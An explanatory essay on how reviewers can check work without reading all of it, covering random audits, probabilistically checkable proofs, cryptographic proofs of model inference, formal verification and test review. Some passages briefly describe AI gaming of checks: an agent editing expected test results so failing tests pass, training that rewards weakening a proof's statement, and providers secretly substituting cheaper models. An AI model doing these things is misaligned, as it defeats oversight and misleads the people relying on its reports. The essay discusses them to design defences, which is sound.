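Checking a sample can also improve the work that nobody reads, if people might face a penalty for submitting careless work. Someone who would gain *g* from carelessness has reason to take care when the probability of a check, *q*, multiplied by the penalty, *F*, is greater than *g*.

Reading and verifying a 10,000-word report with 100 claims costs about $452. A client who fully checks one report in 20 spends an average of $23 per report. If half of the unverified reports contain a serious error and the check always finds it, a contractor who skips verification will be caught on an average of one report in 40. Verification is then worthwhile for the contractor only if the penalty for being caught is more than about $18,000. Few contracts for a single report would include such a penalty, although losing an important client could cost as much.

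Field experiments show that random checks can deter misconduct. *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) describes an experiment with Brazil's federal audit agency, which selects municipalities for audit by public lottery. The agency told the mayors of 120 randomly chosen municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their annual risk of an audit from about 5 percent to 25 percent. The share of purchasing processes with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points. However, the researchers couldn't rule out that officials had moved the corruption to other funds or to a later year.

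The same increase in risk had no measurable effect on the quality of health services. Zamboni and Litschig suggest this may be because officials who break purchasing rules can go to jail, while health workers risk at most their jobs. They add that purchasing leaves documents at each step, but when patients complain that a clinic was closed, the staff can deny it. If this explanation is right, random checks should deter invented references more than shallow analysis, because it is easy to prove that a reference was invented.

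Some cheating continues even when an audit is guaranteed. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied road projects in 608 Indonesian villages and had engineers dig samples out of the finished roads to estimate what each had really cost. Telling a village that it would definitely be audited, when the usual chance was 4 percent, reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, but nearly 20 percent of the money was still missing. The auditors mostly found procedural violations rather than proof of theft, and criminal prosecutions were rare. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to relatives, which suggests that some had switched to another form of corruption.

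Independent records may do more than audits. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) found that Danish taxpayers declared more income after a letter threatening an audit, and that the effect grew with the probability stated in the letter. But the difference between kinds of income was larger, with evasion at 37 percent for income that people reported themselves and 0.3 percent for income that someone else, such as an employer, also reported. An agent's statement that its program passed every test is like self-reported income, while a log that a separate system keeps, and that the agent can't edit, is more like the employer's report.

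Penalties don't work on a language model as they do on a mayor or a taxpayer. Developers can reduce a model's reward during training when a spot check finds a fault, but a fine after delivery affects only the person or company that submitted the work. The submitter may not know about the error, and the fine helps only if it leads them to look for errors or use a more reliable model. If they look by reading everything, the fine has moved the work of review to them.

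### When the producer can predict the sample

Random checks lose much of their value if producers know where or when they will happen. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many air-quality stations take readings just once every six days. A station on this schedule costs about half as much to run as a daily one, and the EPA publishes the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite data to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days.

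The air near these stations contained 1.6 percent less particle pollution on monitored days than on other days. The gap was over 7 percent when a county had recently come close to the legal limit. The gap disappeared after a station closed, and Zou found no six-day pattern around stations that took readings every day. Cities were also 10 percent more likely on monitored days to issue a public warning asking residents to pollute less, so local governments may have helped cause the gap.

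The EPA's own inspectors later found a similar problem. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reports that fine-particle pollution was about 9 percent higher when stations on a three-day schedule were off, and about 4 percent higher when stations meant to run daily were off. The inspectors didn't find proof of deliberate cheating at any particular station. They recommended limiting access to the schedule and regularly comparing the readings with other measurements, and the EPA agreed to both.

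A predictable check can improve behaviour temporarily. Zamboni and Litschig cite a study of Puerto Rico, where towns knew when their audits were due. Audits shortly before an election reduced corruption by about 67 percent in the short run, but later audits found no difference between these towns and the others.

Computer scientists have studied an even harder case, in which an opponent can alter the data while the tester is reading it. In *Property Testing with Online Adversaries*, Ben-Eliezer, Kelman and colleagues (2023) mention someone covering up fraud while handing records to investigators. The linearity test is vulnerable to such an opponent because once the tester has read *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*), the opponent knows that *f*(*x* ⊕ *y*) is likely to be next and can erase it. A better tester first reads many random entries, then combines the inputs of a random selection of them to choose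 its next lookup, which leaves the opponent too many possibilities to erase.

For some properties, random sampling fails if an opponent can erase one entry after each lookup. One such property is whether a list is in order. Half of the entries in the list 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on would have to change to put it in order, but the only numbers in the wrong order relative to each other are the pairs 2 and 1, 4 and 3, and so on. Each time the tester reads one number in a pair, the opponent can erase the other. The tester therefore never finds two numbers in the wrong order, even if it continues until no entries are left.

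Reviewers can prevent this by keeping a fixed copy of the work and choosing the sample only after the producer has submitted it. They also have to avoid predictable habits, because a producer can tell what will be checked if a reviewer always reads the summary, the first few pages and the conclusion. If the people who rate a model's answers during training read mainly those parts, training will improve those parts most, even if nobody intends it.

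## Can a proof be written so that a few spot checks are enough?

If an ordinary report contains a single wrong sentence, a reader who checks a random sample will usually miss it. Someone writing a formal proof can avoid this problem by rewriting the proof in a code that turns one false step into errors almost everywhere, so that a checker who looks at a few random places will almost certainly find one.

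### Spreading an error over the whole text

The message 2, 5, 10 can be encoded with a polynomial. Exactly one polynomial of degree 2 or less (an expression of the form *ax*² + *bx* + *c*) has these values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, namely *x*² + 1. To encode the message, the author writes down this polynomial's values at many more points. If a liar changes the third number to 11, the only such polynomial that fits is *x*² + 1 + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)/2, which differs from the original everywhere except at *x* = 1 and *x* = 2.

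| *x* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest encoding | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 26 | 37 | 50 | 65 |
| Liar's encoding | 2 | 5 | 11 | 20 | 32 | 47 | 65 | 86 |

The two rows agree only at *x* = 1 and *x* = 2. Two different polynomials of degree *d* or less can agree at no more than *d* points, because their difference is also a polynomial of degree *d* or less and can equal zero at no more than *d* points. The rule still holds if we keep only remainders after division by a prime number, which stops the values from growing. With the prime 101, the two encodings differ at 99 of the 101 possible values of *x*, so one random lookup tells them apart about 98 percent of the time.

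A 10,000-word report, with one number for each word, gives a polynomial of degree at most 9,999. With a prime near 1 million, changing a single word changes at least 99 percent of the entries in the encoded text, but that text is 100 times as long as the original.

A liar could also copy the honest table and alter only the entry at *x* = 3, so that the table no longer comes from a polynomial of degree 2. A test much like the one for linear functions deals with this. Every polynomial of degree 2 or less satisfies

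*f*(*x*) − 3*f*(*x* + *h*) + 3*f*(*x* + 2*h*) − *f*(*x* + 3*h*) = 0

for all *x* and *h*, so a checker can choose both at random and look up four entries. A table that is far from every such polynomial will often fail. One with a few altered entries will usually pass, but the checker can get round these as with a linear function, here by working out each entry from three random others.

### Turning a false step into a false equation

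Suppose a computer claims to have squared a number 999 times, keeping the remainder after division by a prime each time. Its record has 1,000 lines, and each should be the square of the one before. The *prover*, the party that wants others to accept the result, encodes the record as a polynomial *T*, where *T*(1) is the first line and *T*(1,000) the last. If every step is right, *T*(*x* + 1) − *T*(*x*)² equals zero at *x* = 1, 2, and so on up to 999. It is then a multiple of *Z*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)…(*x* − 999), and the prover writes out a second table, *Q*, for the other factor:

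*T*(*x* + 1) − *T*(*x*)² = *Z*(*x*) × *Q*(*x*)

The checker chooses a random *x*, looks up *T*(*x*), *T*(*x* + 1) and *Q*(*x*), and compares the two sides. If step 400 is false, the right side is zero at *x* = 400 for any *Q*, but the left side isn't. The two sides are therefore different polynomials of degree 1,998 or less, so they agree at no more than 1,998 points. With a prime near 2 billion, a check misses the false step about one time in a million. The checker would have to read nearly every line of the original record to be as sure.

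The checker must also confirm that the record starts with the right number and ends with the claimed answer, and that *T* and *Q* are close to polynomials. The simple test above would need 1,001 lookups at this degree. Practical systems use tests in which the number of lookups grows only with the logarithm of the record's length.

### One reliable computer and many unreliable ones

*Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) showed that every formal proof and every computation has an encoding of this kind. One motivation was proofs too long for one person to check, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof by a large team of mathematicians runs to some 15,000 pages. The paper also proposed a use in computing, where "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers". The supercomputers' hardware and software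 may contain any fault, because only the small checking program has to be trustworthy.

Encoding a proof of length *N* takes time *N* to the power 1 + *ε*, where *ε* can be as small as the prover likes. Checking the encoded proof takes time proportional to a power of log *N*, but that power rises as *ε* falls. For a computation of a billion steps, log *N* is about 30, so the checker needs around 900 steps if the power is 2, but 729 million if it is 6, which saves little. This is one reason the result stayed theoretical for so long.

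Babai and colleagues also require the claim to be written in an error-correcting code. Otherwise a cheater could change one digit of the claim and supply a valid proof of the altered version, and a checker who reads only a few places would rarely notice the change.

### The PCP theorem

In 1992 Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra, followed by Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy, cut the amount of reading to a fixed number of bits. Their result, the *PCP theorem*, concerns *probabilistically checkable proofs* and covers every problem in NP, the class in which each "yes" has a short proof. For some constant *q*, every true claim of length *n* has a proof, no longer than a fixed power of *n*, with these properties:

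- The checker uses a number of random bits proportional to log *n* and reads *q* bits of the proof.
- A correct proof always passes.
- If the claim is false, anything the prover writes fails with probability at least 1/2.

The checker reads the same number of bits, *q*, whether the proof has a thousand lines or a trillion. Twenty independent checks reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to less than one in a million. Johan Håstad later showed that three bits per check are enough if the checker is allowed to accept false claims slightly more than half the time and very occasionally reject a correct proof.

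Irit Dinur found a much simpler proof of the theorem in 2005. She starts with a network in which each link is a rule about the two points it joins, for instance that they must have different colours. If the claim is false, no colouring obeys every rule, but a cheater may need to break only one rule in a million. Dinur replaces the network with a larger one in which the cheater must break at least twice as large a share of the rules. Roughly, each new point holds copies of the colours of many nearby points, and each new rule compares the copies along a path, so one broken rule in the original network breaks many in the new one.

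The doubling continues until the share reaches a fixed level. If that level were 1 percent, a share of one in a million would take 14 rounds to reach it, and a checker could then find a broken rule 95 percent of the time by testing about 300 rules at random. Each round multiplies the size of the network by a constant, so the final proof is much longer than the original but not impossibly long.

### Asking a distant computer

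These results assume that the prover has finished writing before the checker chooses where to look. A company that rents out computers could instead make up each entry after the checker asks for it. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008), in *Delegating Computation*, avoid this problem with an *interactive proof*, a series of questions that catches even a cheating prover who adapts to them.

The computation is arranged in layers of simple operations. The checker starts from the claimed output and, with the prover's help, reduces it to a claim about one random point in the encoding of the layer before. The checker repeats this back to the input, then does the last calculation alone. The main tool is the *sumcheck* protocol, which tests a claimed sum, such as the prover's claim that *g*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + *x* + 2*xy* adds up to 8 over the four cases in which *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

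1. The prover adds up the two cases for *y* and sends the result, 4*x* + 2. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 6, add up to 8.
2. The checker picks a random *x*, say 5, where the formula gives 22.
3. The prover sends *g*(5, *y*) = 6 + 10*y*. Its values at 0 and 1 are 6 and 16, which add up to 22.
4. The checker picks a random *y*, say 3, where the formula gives 36, and calculates *g*(5, 3) directly. It is also 36.

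A prover who claimed 9 would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 5*x* + 2, which matches the true formula only at *x* = 0. For any other *x*, the prover must then defend a new false number, and the checker's own calculation at the end will probably expose it. With 30 variables, the sum has more than a billion terms, but the conversation has only 30 rounds.

For an input of length *n* and a computation of *S* operations in *d* layers, the checker's time is proportional to (*n* + *d*) times a power of log *S*. The prover's time is at most a fixed power of *S*. A false result passes at most half the time, however powerful the prover is, and repeating the check lowers that rate as far as the checker wants. The checker saves a lot of time when many operations can run in parallel. If each operation has to wait for the one before it, *d* is as large as *S*, and checking saves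 no time over doing the whole computation.

### Short proofs that anyone can check

Cryptography can also stop the prover from changing the text. A *hash function* turns any data into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. In a scheme by Joe Kilian, the prover hashes every entry of the encoded proof, then repeatedly hashes the fingerprints in pairs until only one is left, and sends this final fingerprint to the checker first. When the checker later asks for an entry, the prover also sends the fingerprints that connect it to the final one. For a proof with a billion entries, each requested entry comes with 30 fingerprints, which take up less than a kilobyte.

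Silvio Micali removed the need for the prover and verifier to exchange messages. The prover calculates the "random" questions by hashing what it has written so far, and the answers form a document that anyone can check later. The guarantee is weaker than in an interactive proof, because a prover with enough computing power could cheat. Cryptographers call such documents *SNARKs*, short for succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge. Many are also *zero-knowledge*, meaning they reveal nothing about the prover's private data. Some blockchains already use them to confirm large batches of transactions without repeating each one.

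In *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, Walfish and Blumberg (2015) described the field's progress as "from theoretical possibility to near practicality". The main obstacle is still the amount of computation the prover needs. *Jolt Atlas* reports that in general-purpose systems, proving takes 100,000 to 1 million times as much computation as running the program.

### Proofs that a model wrote a text

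Neural networks are easier to prove things about than most programs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that they consist mostly of matrix multiplications, and that each entry of a matrix product is the kind of sum that sumcheck handles. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that define it. After answering a prompt, the provider encodes all the intermediate values and proves that they follow from the weights and the prompt. For functions that aren't simple arithmetic, the provider proves that each input and output appear together in a published table.

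Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents a system that does this for whole replies on a single graphics chip (GPU). The table compares it with zkLLM, an older system measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and with the prototype from Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which checks only a sample of the computation.

| System | Size of model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
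|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion weights | 388 s | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s |
| Sable, 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | 450 s | 8.4 MB | 10.8 s |

Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. Solberg's comparison with zkLLM, which also used a GPU, shows a 40- to 64-fold reduction in time per weight and token. A year earlier, *DiFR* (2025) cited a time of 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. Sable takes about 0.02 seconds per token for a much larger model, but comparing those two figures exaggerates the progress because the earlier system ran on ordinary processors.

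Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a defence against services that secretly substitute a cheaper model. It has been used on the largest model so far, Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights and uses 16 billion of them for each token. FlashProve's proofs are about 19 MB and hide the weights, whereas about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal them, so Sable suits only models that are already public. But a FlashProve proof by default confirms only one token, while Sable covers every token of a reply. Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what a normal system takes to process the same prompt.

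Both systems prove statements about an altered version of the model. Normal AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations, so the same model can give slightly different numbers on different runs. Solberg therefore converts the model to exact whole-number arithmetic. In tests on ordinary text, the converted model's first choice for the next token matched the original's 86 percent of the time. Two other converted models scored at most 1.7 points below their originals on tests of general knowledge and school maths. To use these proofs, a provider has to serve customers the converted model.

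Song's prototype works with the normal model and accepts small rounding differences, but it cannot guarantee that the whole computation is correct. At its default settings it examines 315 random pieces, and a provider could skip just under half of the work on every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10 percent takes 2,073 pieces. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also saves time by sampling. In one test, it divided a computation into 47 parts and proved the first, the last and five random ones, which took 22 percent of the time needed to prove all 47. If a provider replaced the whole model, any of the proved parts could reveal it. If only one of the 45 middle parts were false, the five random checks would have an 11 percent chance of catching it.

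### What the proofs can't establish

The checker always needs a formal claim, such as "this program, given this input, produces this output", and has to read both the claim and the input. Adding up a million invoices takes about as long as reading them, so a proof of the total would save no time. The checker can accept a fingerprint of the invoices instead of reading them, but then has to trust whoever made the fingerprint.

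Somebody also has to translate the claim into equations, and mistakes are easy to make. If the equations keep only remainders after division by 101, a company could "prove" that two payments of 60 add up to 19, because 120 leaves a remainder of 19. Solberg prevents this by adding limits on the size of every number.

Even a flawless proof covers only the computation stated in the claim. If an analyst totals the wrong column, the proof that the total is correct will still pass. A provider can publish the fingerprint of a worthless model and prove that the model ran. Anyone can calculate a public model's fingerprint from its weights, but if the model is secret, somebody has to confirm that the fingerprint belongs to the model that safety testers examined. Song also says that FlashProve-Next doesn't guarantee that information from outside tools is true.

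These proofs save computing time, but code review and publishing are short of human time. A team that doubts an agent's claim that its program passed every test can run the tests again. If the tests take one minute, generating a proof that they passed would take between 69 days and nearly two years on the same machine, at the general-purpose rates in *Jolt Atlas* (2026).

A proof is more useful when the checker can't repeat the computation, such as when the weights are secret. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way to prove how well a secret model does on inputs that an auditor chooses. For a model with 13 billion weights and an input of 512 tokens, the proof would take about 131 seconds, an estimate based on timings of the individual operations. Anthropic suggests that proofs of which model produced a reply could also help verify that companies keep to agreed limits on the pace of AI development.

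Solberg's longest proof covers 16,384 tokens, enough for the 10,000-word report, and would cost about 28 cents at the same GPU price. It would show that a particular model wrote the report in response to a particular prompt. But the proof would be valid even if every claim in the report were false, so a reviewer would still have to spend $452 worth of time reading the report and checking its claims.

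## Can people review the specification and the tests instead of the work itself?

A *machine-checked proof* can save a reviewer much of the reading, because it establishes that a theorem is true or that a program meets a written requirement for every possible input. The author writes each step in a formal language, and a small, trusted checker confirms that the step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checker goes through the entire proof rather than a few random places, but computer time costs little. People have to read only the statement being proved.

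### Theorems with proofs that nobody reads

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that equal balls can't be packed more densely than in the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, where they fill about 74 percent of the space. Samuel Ferguson and Thomas Hales proved this in 1998, using long computer calculations as well as ordinary argument. The referees checked many claims and found them essentially correct, but they couldn't reliably check every step. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that the full proof was published only in 2006, without complete certification from the referees.

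By then Hales had started a project to write a proof that a computer could check. A team of 22 published the result 12 years after he announced the plan. They mainly used HOL Light, a *proof assistant* (a program for writing and checking formal proofs). Other parts of the program can suggest steps, but its *kernel*, a few hundred lines of code with ten rules of inference and three axioms, checks every step and rejects wrong ones. Checking nearly a thousand inequalities in the proof took about 5,000 hours of processor time. The team also corrected hundreds of small errors and a more serious one in a central estimate of the original proof.

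People still had to confirm that the computer had proved the right theorem. For balls of radius 1, the formal statement is that every packing has a constant *c* such that, for every *r* of at least 1, the number of balls with centres inside a sphere of radius *r* is at most

π*r*³/√18 + *c* × *r*²

Each ball has 1/*r*³ of the sphere's volume, so dividing by *r*³ shows that the balls fill at most π/√18 + *c*/*r* of the sphere. As the sphere grows, *c*/*r* shrinks towards zero, leaving Kepler's figure of π/√18, or about 0.74.

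A reader also has to check the definitions, because a proof that used the wrong definition of distance would be valid but irrelevant. To help with this, Hales and colleagues proved familiar facts about their definitions of distance, square roots, π and so on. An auditor should also confirm that nobody has added an axiom, since one false axiom can make anything provable. The team thought a mistake was most likely in a single statement that they had translated by hand from another proof assistant.

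AI has made machine-checked proofs much quicker to write. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete machine-checked proof in 11 days. That proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. One person working full time at 200 lines an hour would need about 34 years to read it, but the theorem's statement takes less than a minute to read and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers.

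A proof like this shows that a theorem is true but may not help anyone understand why. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They write that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. AI companies often rush to announce solutions without isolating the new methods or citing earlier work. The medallists fear that producing "true/false" statements ever faster could stifle new ideas. Machine checking doesn't address this concern, because it establishes only whether a statement is true.

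Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before. Mathematicians already rely on some arguments too long for any one person to absorb. Nguyen adds that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces. That may be acceptable for one important theorem, but every new proof also has to be interpreted, and mathematicians take years to train.

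### How long are the specification, the code and the proof?

People who use a program usually care more about whether it works than why, so a proof that offers no insight is more useful to them than to a mathematician. For software, the statement to prove is a *specification*, which states what a program must do, separately from the code that does it.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the lengths of seL4's code and proof and reports that the work took 20 person-years. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who verified the kernel, reported in 2009 that its most abstract specification had about 4,900 lines.

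| | Lines | Time to read at 200 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 4,900 | 25 hours |
| Code in the language C | 8,700 | 44 hours |
| Proof | 200,000 | 1,000 hours |

Reading the specification instead of the code saves only 19 hours, and perhaps nothing for a programmer who isn't used to formal logic. The main benefit is greater certainty, because the proof establishes that the kernel's code follows its specification for every input, while careful reviewers find a little over half of the defects in ordinary code. But the proof took more than four hours of work per line of C. Other projects have also needed long proofs. CompCert's are eight times as long as the verified compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

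Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are well suited to writing formal proofs because a made-up step does no harm. The proof checker rejects it, and the model tries again. Kleppmann would rather have AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code.

Reviewing the specification instead of the work saves the most effort when the specification is short. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a one-sentence requirement for a blockchain: any transaction the network accepts must be able to pay its fee when it runs. In July 2025, proving by hand that a model of the system met this requirement took four person-weeks. The company guesses that agents could now reduce that to less than one person-week, but it hasn't reported repeating the proof.

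### Proofs that 123 libraries don't crash

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries were all already in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs by *fuzzing*, or running them on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures.

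Fuzzing can't try every input. There are about 18 quintillion inputs of just eight bytes, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than 580,000 years. A proof covers every input because it is an argument about what the program does with any of them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that Anthropic's project automatically converted existing fuzz tests into specifications. Claude then proved that the programs wouldn't fail on any input of up to 64 MB.

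The exact claim is that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed *assertion* (a condition that programmers write into the code for the computer to check). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the claim applies to 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library.

The proofs came to about 180 million lines in total, with around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. While writing them, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of faults that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could make the program write beyond the memory set aside for them.

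These proofs concern the compiled programs, so nobody has to trust the compiler or a simplified description of the source code, but they depend on a model of the RISC-V chip and the Linux system around it. They don't cover faults in how threads run concurrently, in how a program links to other libraries when it starts, or in the hardware. They also leave out any library code that the 239 entry points don't reach.

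A useless program can also meet this specification. A library that ignored its input and returned nothing would never crash, so it would pass unless an assertion checked the result. In one case, the project came closer to establishing full correctness by proving that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard for its format.

### A specification for sorting a list

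Even a simple function's specification can leave out something essential. Suppose a function has to sort a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that no number in the output be larger than the next one. A function that always returned an empty list would meet this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. A machine-checked proof that the function meets the specification would therefore be valid.

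The specification is missing the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. The table shows what can still go wrong with the list 3, 1, 3 as the author adds requirements one at a time.

| Requirement | A wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | An empty list |
| The input and output contain the same values | 1, 3 |
| The input and output have the same length | 1, 1, 3 |
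| Each value appears equally often in both | None |

The complete version allows only 1, 3, 3, but it may still not be enough in practice. It sets no limit on running time, so a function that tried every possible order would pass, although 20 different items have more than 2 quintillion orders. If the function sorts bank transactions by date, it could also swap two transactions from the same day and put a withdrawal before the deposit that covered it.

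Someone who knows what the list is for can quickly find these gaps in a four-line specification, but they are much harder to see in one with 4,900 lines. The proof checker gives no warning of them, because every proof it accepts is correct for the specification as written.

### When AI writes the specification

A specification can also fail because of an impossible assumption. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave a deliberately wrong piece of reasoning to tools that translate mathematics into formal language. The reasoning was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. One tool kept the wrong answer but restricted *x* to the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is impossible, so the tool had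 turned a false claim into a provable one.

Tolmach and Klaus also report a benchmark in which an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into statements that compiled 89.5 percent of the time but matched the original meaning only 60.5 percent of the time. In another, leading models wrote formal descriptions of real programs that scored nearly 100 percent for syntax but about 46 percent for agreement with the code. When the researchers asked Claude to describe Etcd, which keeps data consistent across several computers, it essentially returned a description from the appendix of a well-known paper. That description passed every check but had little to do with how Etcd works.

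Results on self-contained programming problems are better. According to ScienceToStartup, Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8 percent of the problems in CLEVER, a benchmark for verified programming, and also did well at writing and verifying whole programs. The benchmark's automatic scoring accepted its specifications for 81.3 percent of the problems. Since the scoring depends on a reference specification, some of the rejected specifications may be valid, but a person would have to compare them with the reference to find out.

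Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they benefit if customers believe they need experts. But their concern is reasonable, because training that rewards a model for completing proofs can also reward it for changing the statement to one that is easier to prove.

An unreviewed specification can still help find bugs. Tolmach and Klaus mention that the head of Claude Code had a model write formal descriptions of one of Anthropic's programs, which led to 16 pull requests with fixes. A team can judge each fix on its own, but it would need to review the specification before concluding that the program had no bugs left.

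An easy way to test a formal description is to run it and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. The Anthropic and Theorem project made a similar comparison for an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that handles part of the Python language. Claude had proved that the interpreter followed a formal description of Python, but the description could have been wrong. On more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, the interpreter and standard Python gave the same result 99.95 percent of the time. According to OpenNET, the remaining 850 or so were known special cases. This is strong evidence that the description is correct for the kinds of program the generator produces, and weaker evidence for other kinds.

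### Tests as partial specifications

Few teams write formal specifications, but most write tests. A typical test gives an input and the result the program should produce, so a set of tests is a specification for those inputs only. If a team tests its sorting function on 3, 1, 2 and on 9, 4, 7, a function that drops repeated numbers will pass.

Tests are often easier to review than code. Someone who can't program can still judge whether an order of $50 should qualify for free delivery. If a change of 1,000 lines comes with 100 test cases like this and each takes 30 seconds to judge, reviewing the cases takes 50 minutes, compared with five hours for the code. But the reviewer also has to think of any missing cases.

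Teams often measure *coverage*, the share of the code that runs during the tests. This can be misleading, because a line can run without any test checking its effect. *Mutation testing* is stricter. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. If all the tests pass on a copy, they don't detect that change. The mutation score is the share of changed copies that fail at least one test.

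Suppose that a shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more, and the team tests one order of $20 and another of $80. The tool makes four changes:

- Delivery is always free.
- Delivery is never free.
- Delivery is free on orders of more than $50.
- Delivery is free on orders of $60 or more.

The test with a $20 order fails when delivery is always free, and the test with an $80 order fails when it never is. Both tests pass with the other two changes, so the mutation score is 50 percent, even though the tests may run every line of the code. Adding a test with an order of exactly $50 raises the score to 100 percent.

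A high score shows that the tests detect changes to the code, but the code may have been wrong from the start. If the shop's rule applies to the price after discounts but both the code and the tests use the price before discounts, the score can be perfect even though customers get free delivery they aren't entitled to. Some changes don't affect the program's results, so a person may have to work out which of the undetected changes the tests should have caught.

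The risk of a shared mistake is greatest when the same AI system writes both the code and the tests. If delivery should be free on orders of "$50 or more" and the model misreads this as "more than $50", it may write code that charges for delivery on a $50 order and a test that expects the charge. Every test then passes, but this shows the reviewer only that the code and the tests agree.

If a model misreads one requirement in 20 and bases both the code and the tests on its reading, the tests will miss a mistake in one requirement in 20. If a different author writes the tests and independently misreads requirements at the same rate, both will misread the same requirement only one time in 400. Even if they always misread it the same way, the tests will miss a mistake in only one requirement in 400. Using a second model to write the tests may help less, because models learn from similar text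 and an ambiguous requirement can mislead them all.

An agent that can edit the tests may make a failing test pass by changing the expected result. A person can prevent this by approving the expected results before the agent starts and keeping them where the agent can't change them.

### Who checks the specification?

*libshrincs* (2026) presents a proof-of-concept digital signature program with machine-checked proofs written mostly by language models under human guidance. People still have to check whether the definitions describe the intended signature scheme, whether the security property and assumptions are the right ones, and whether the theorem gives a useful level of protection. These questions take far less reading than the proofs, but only someone who knows cryptography can answer them.

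The reviewers also have to be sure that the proof establishes the statement they approved. In *Updates*, gasstationmanager (2026) recommends putting theorem statements in a separate directory and using independent tools to check the finished proofs against them. The developer has also set up a public registry where experts can sign off on the statements.

Readers also need to know how much of a product the proof covers. In October 2025 two companies announced that they would verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that programs have run correctly. Gunton (2026) explains in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work established strong security properties for certain parts of the system. A customer who heard only that it was "formally verified" could easily have expected more. Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technique in *Formal Verification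 is Not Verifiable*, but warns that people use the phrase to mean many different things.

Specifications also grow as people add behaviour that matters to them. For a queue that several parts of a program share, Tolmach and Klaus list decisions that the people writing the specification have to make before they can prove anything, such as whether items have to leave in the order they arrived, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations can't be interrupted. Each decision adds something to read. These decisions also become harder to leave to the model because, as an architect told Stolze and Strässle, models don't push back against a weak specification as an experienced engineer would.

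Sometimes an existing program can serve as the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a system that translates formal code from one language to another and automatically generates a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy. People don't have to write a new specification for each piece of code, so the method can handle large programs without much extra human work. It suits translation and other changes that should leave a program's behaviour the same. But a faithful translation also preserves the original's mistakes, and people still have to write requirements for new features.

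### Work that has no specification

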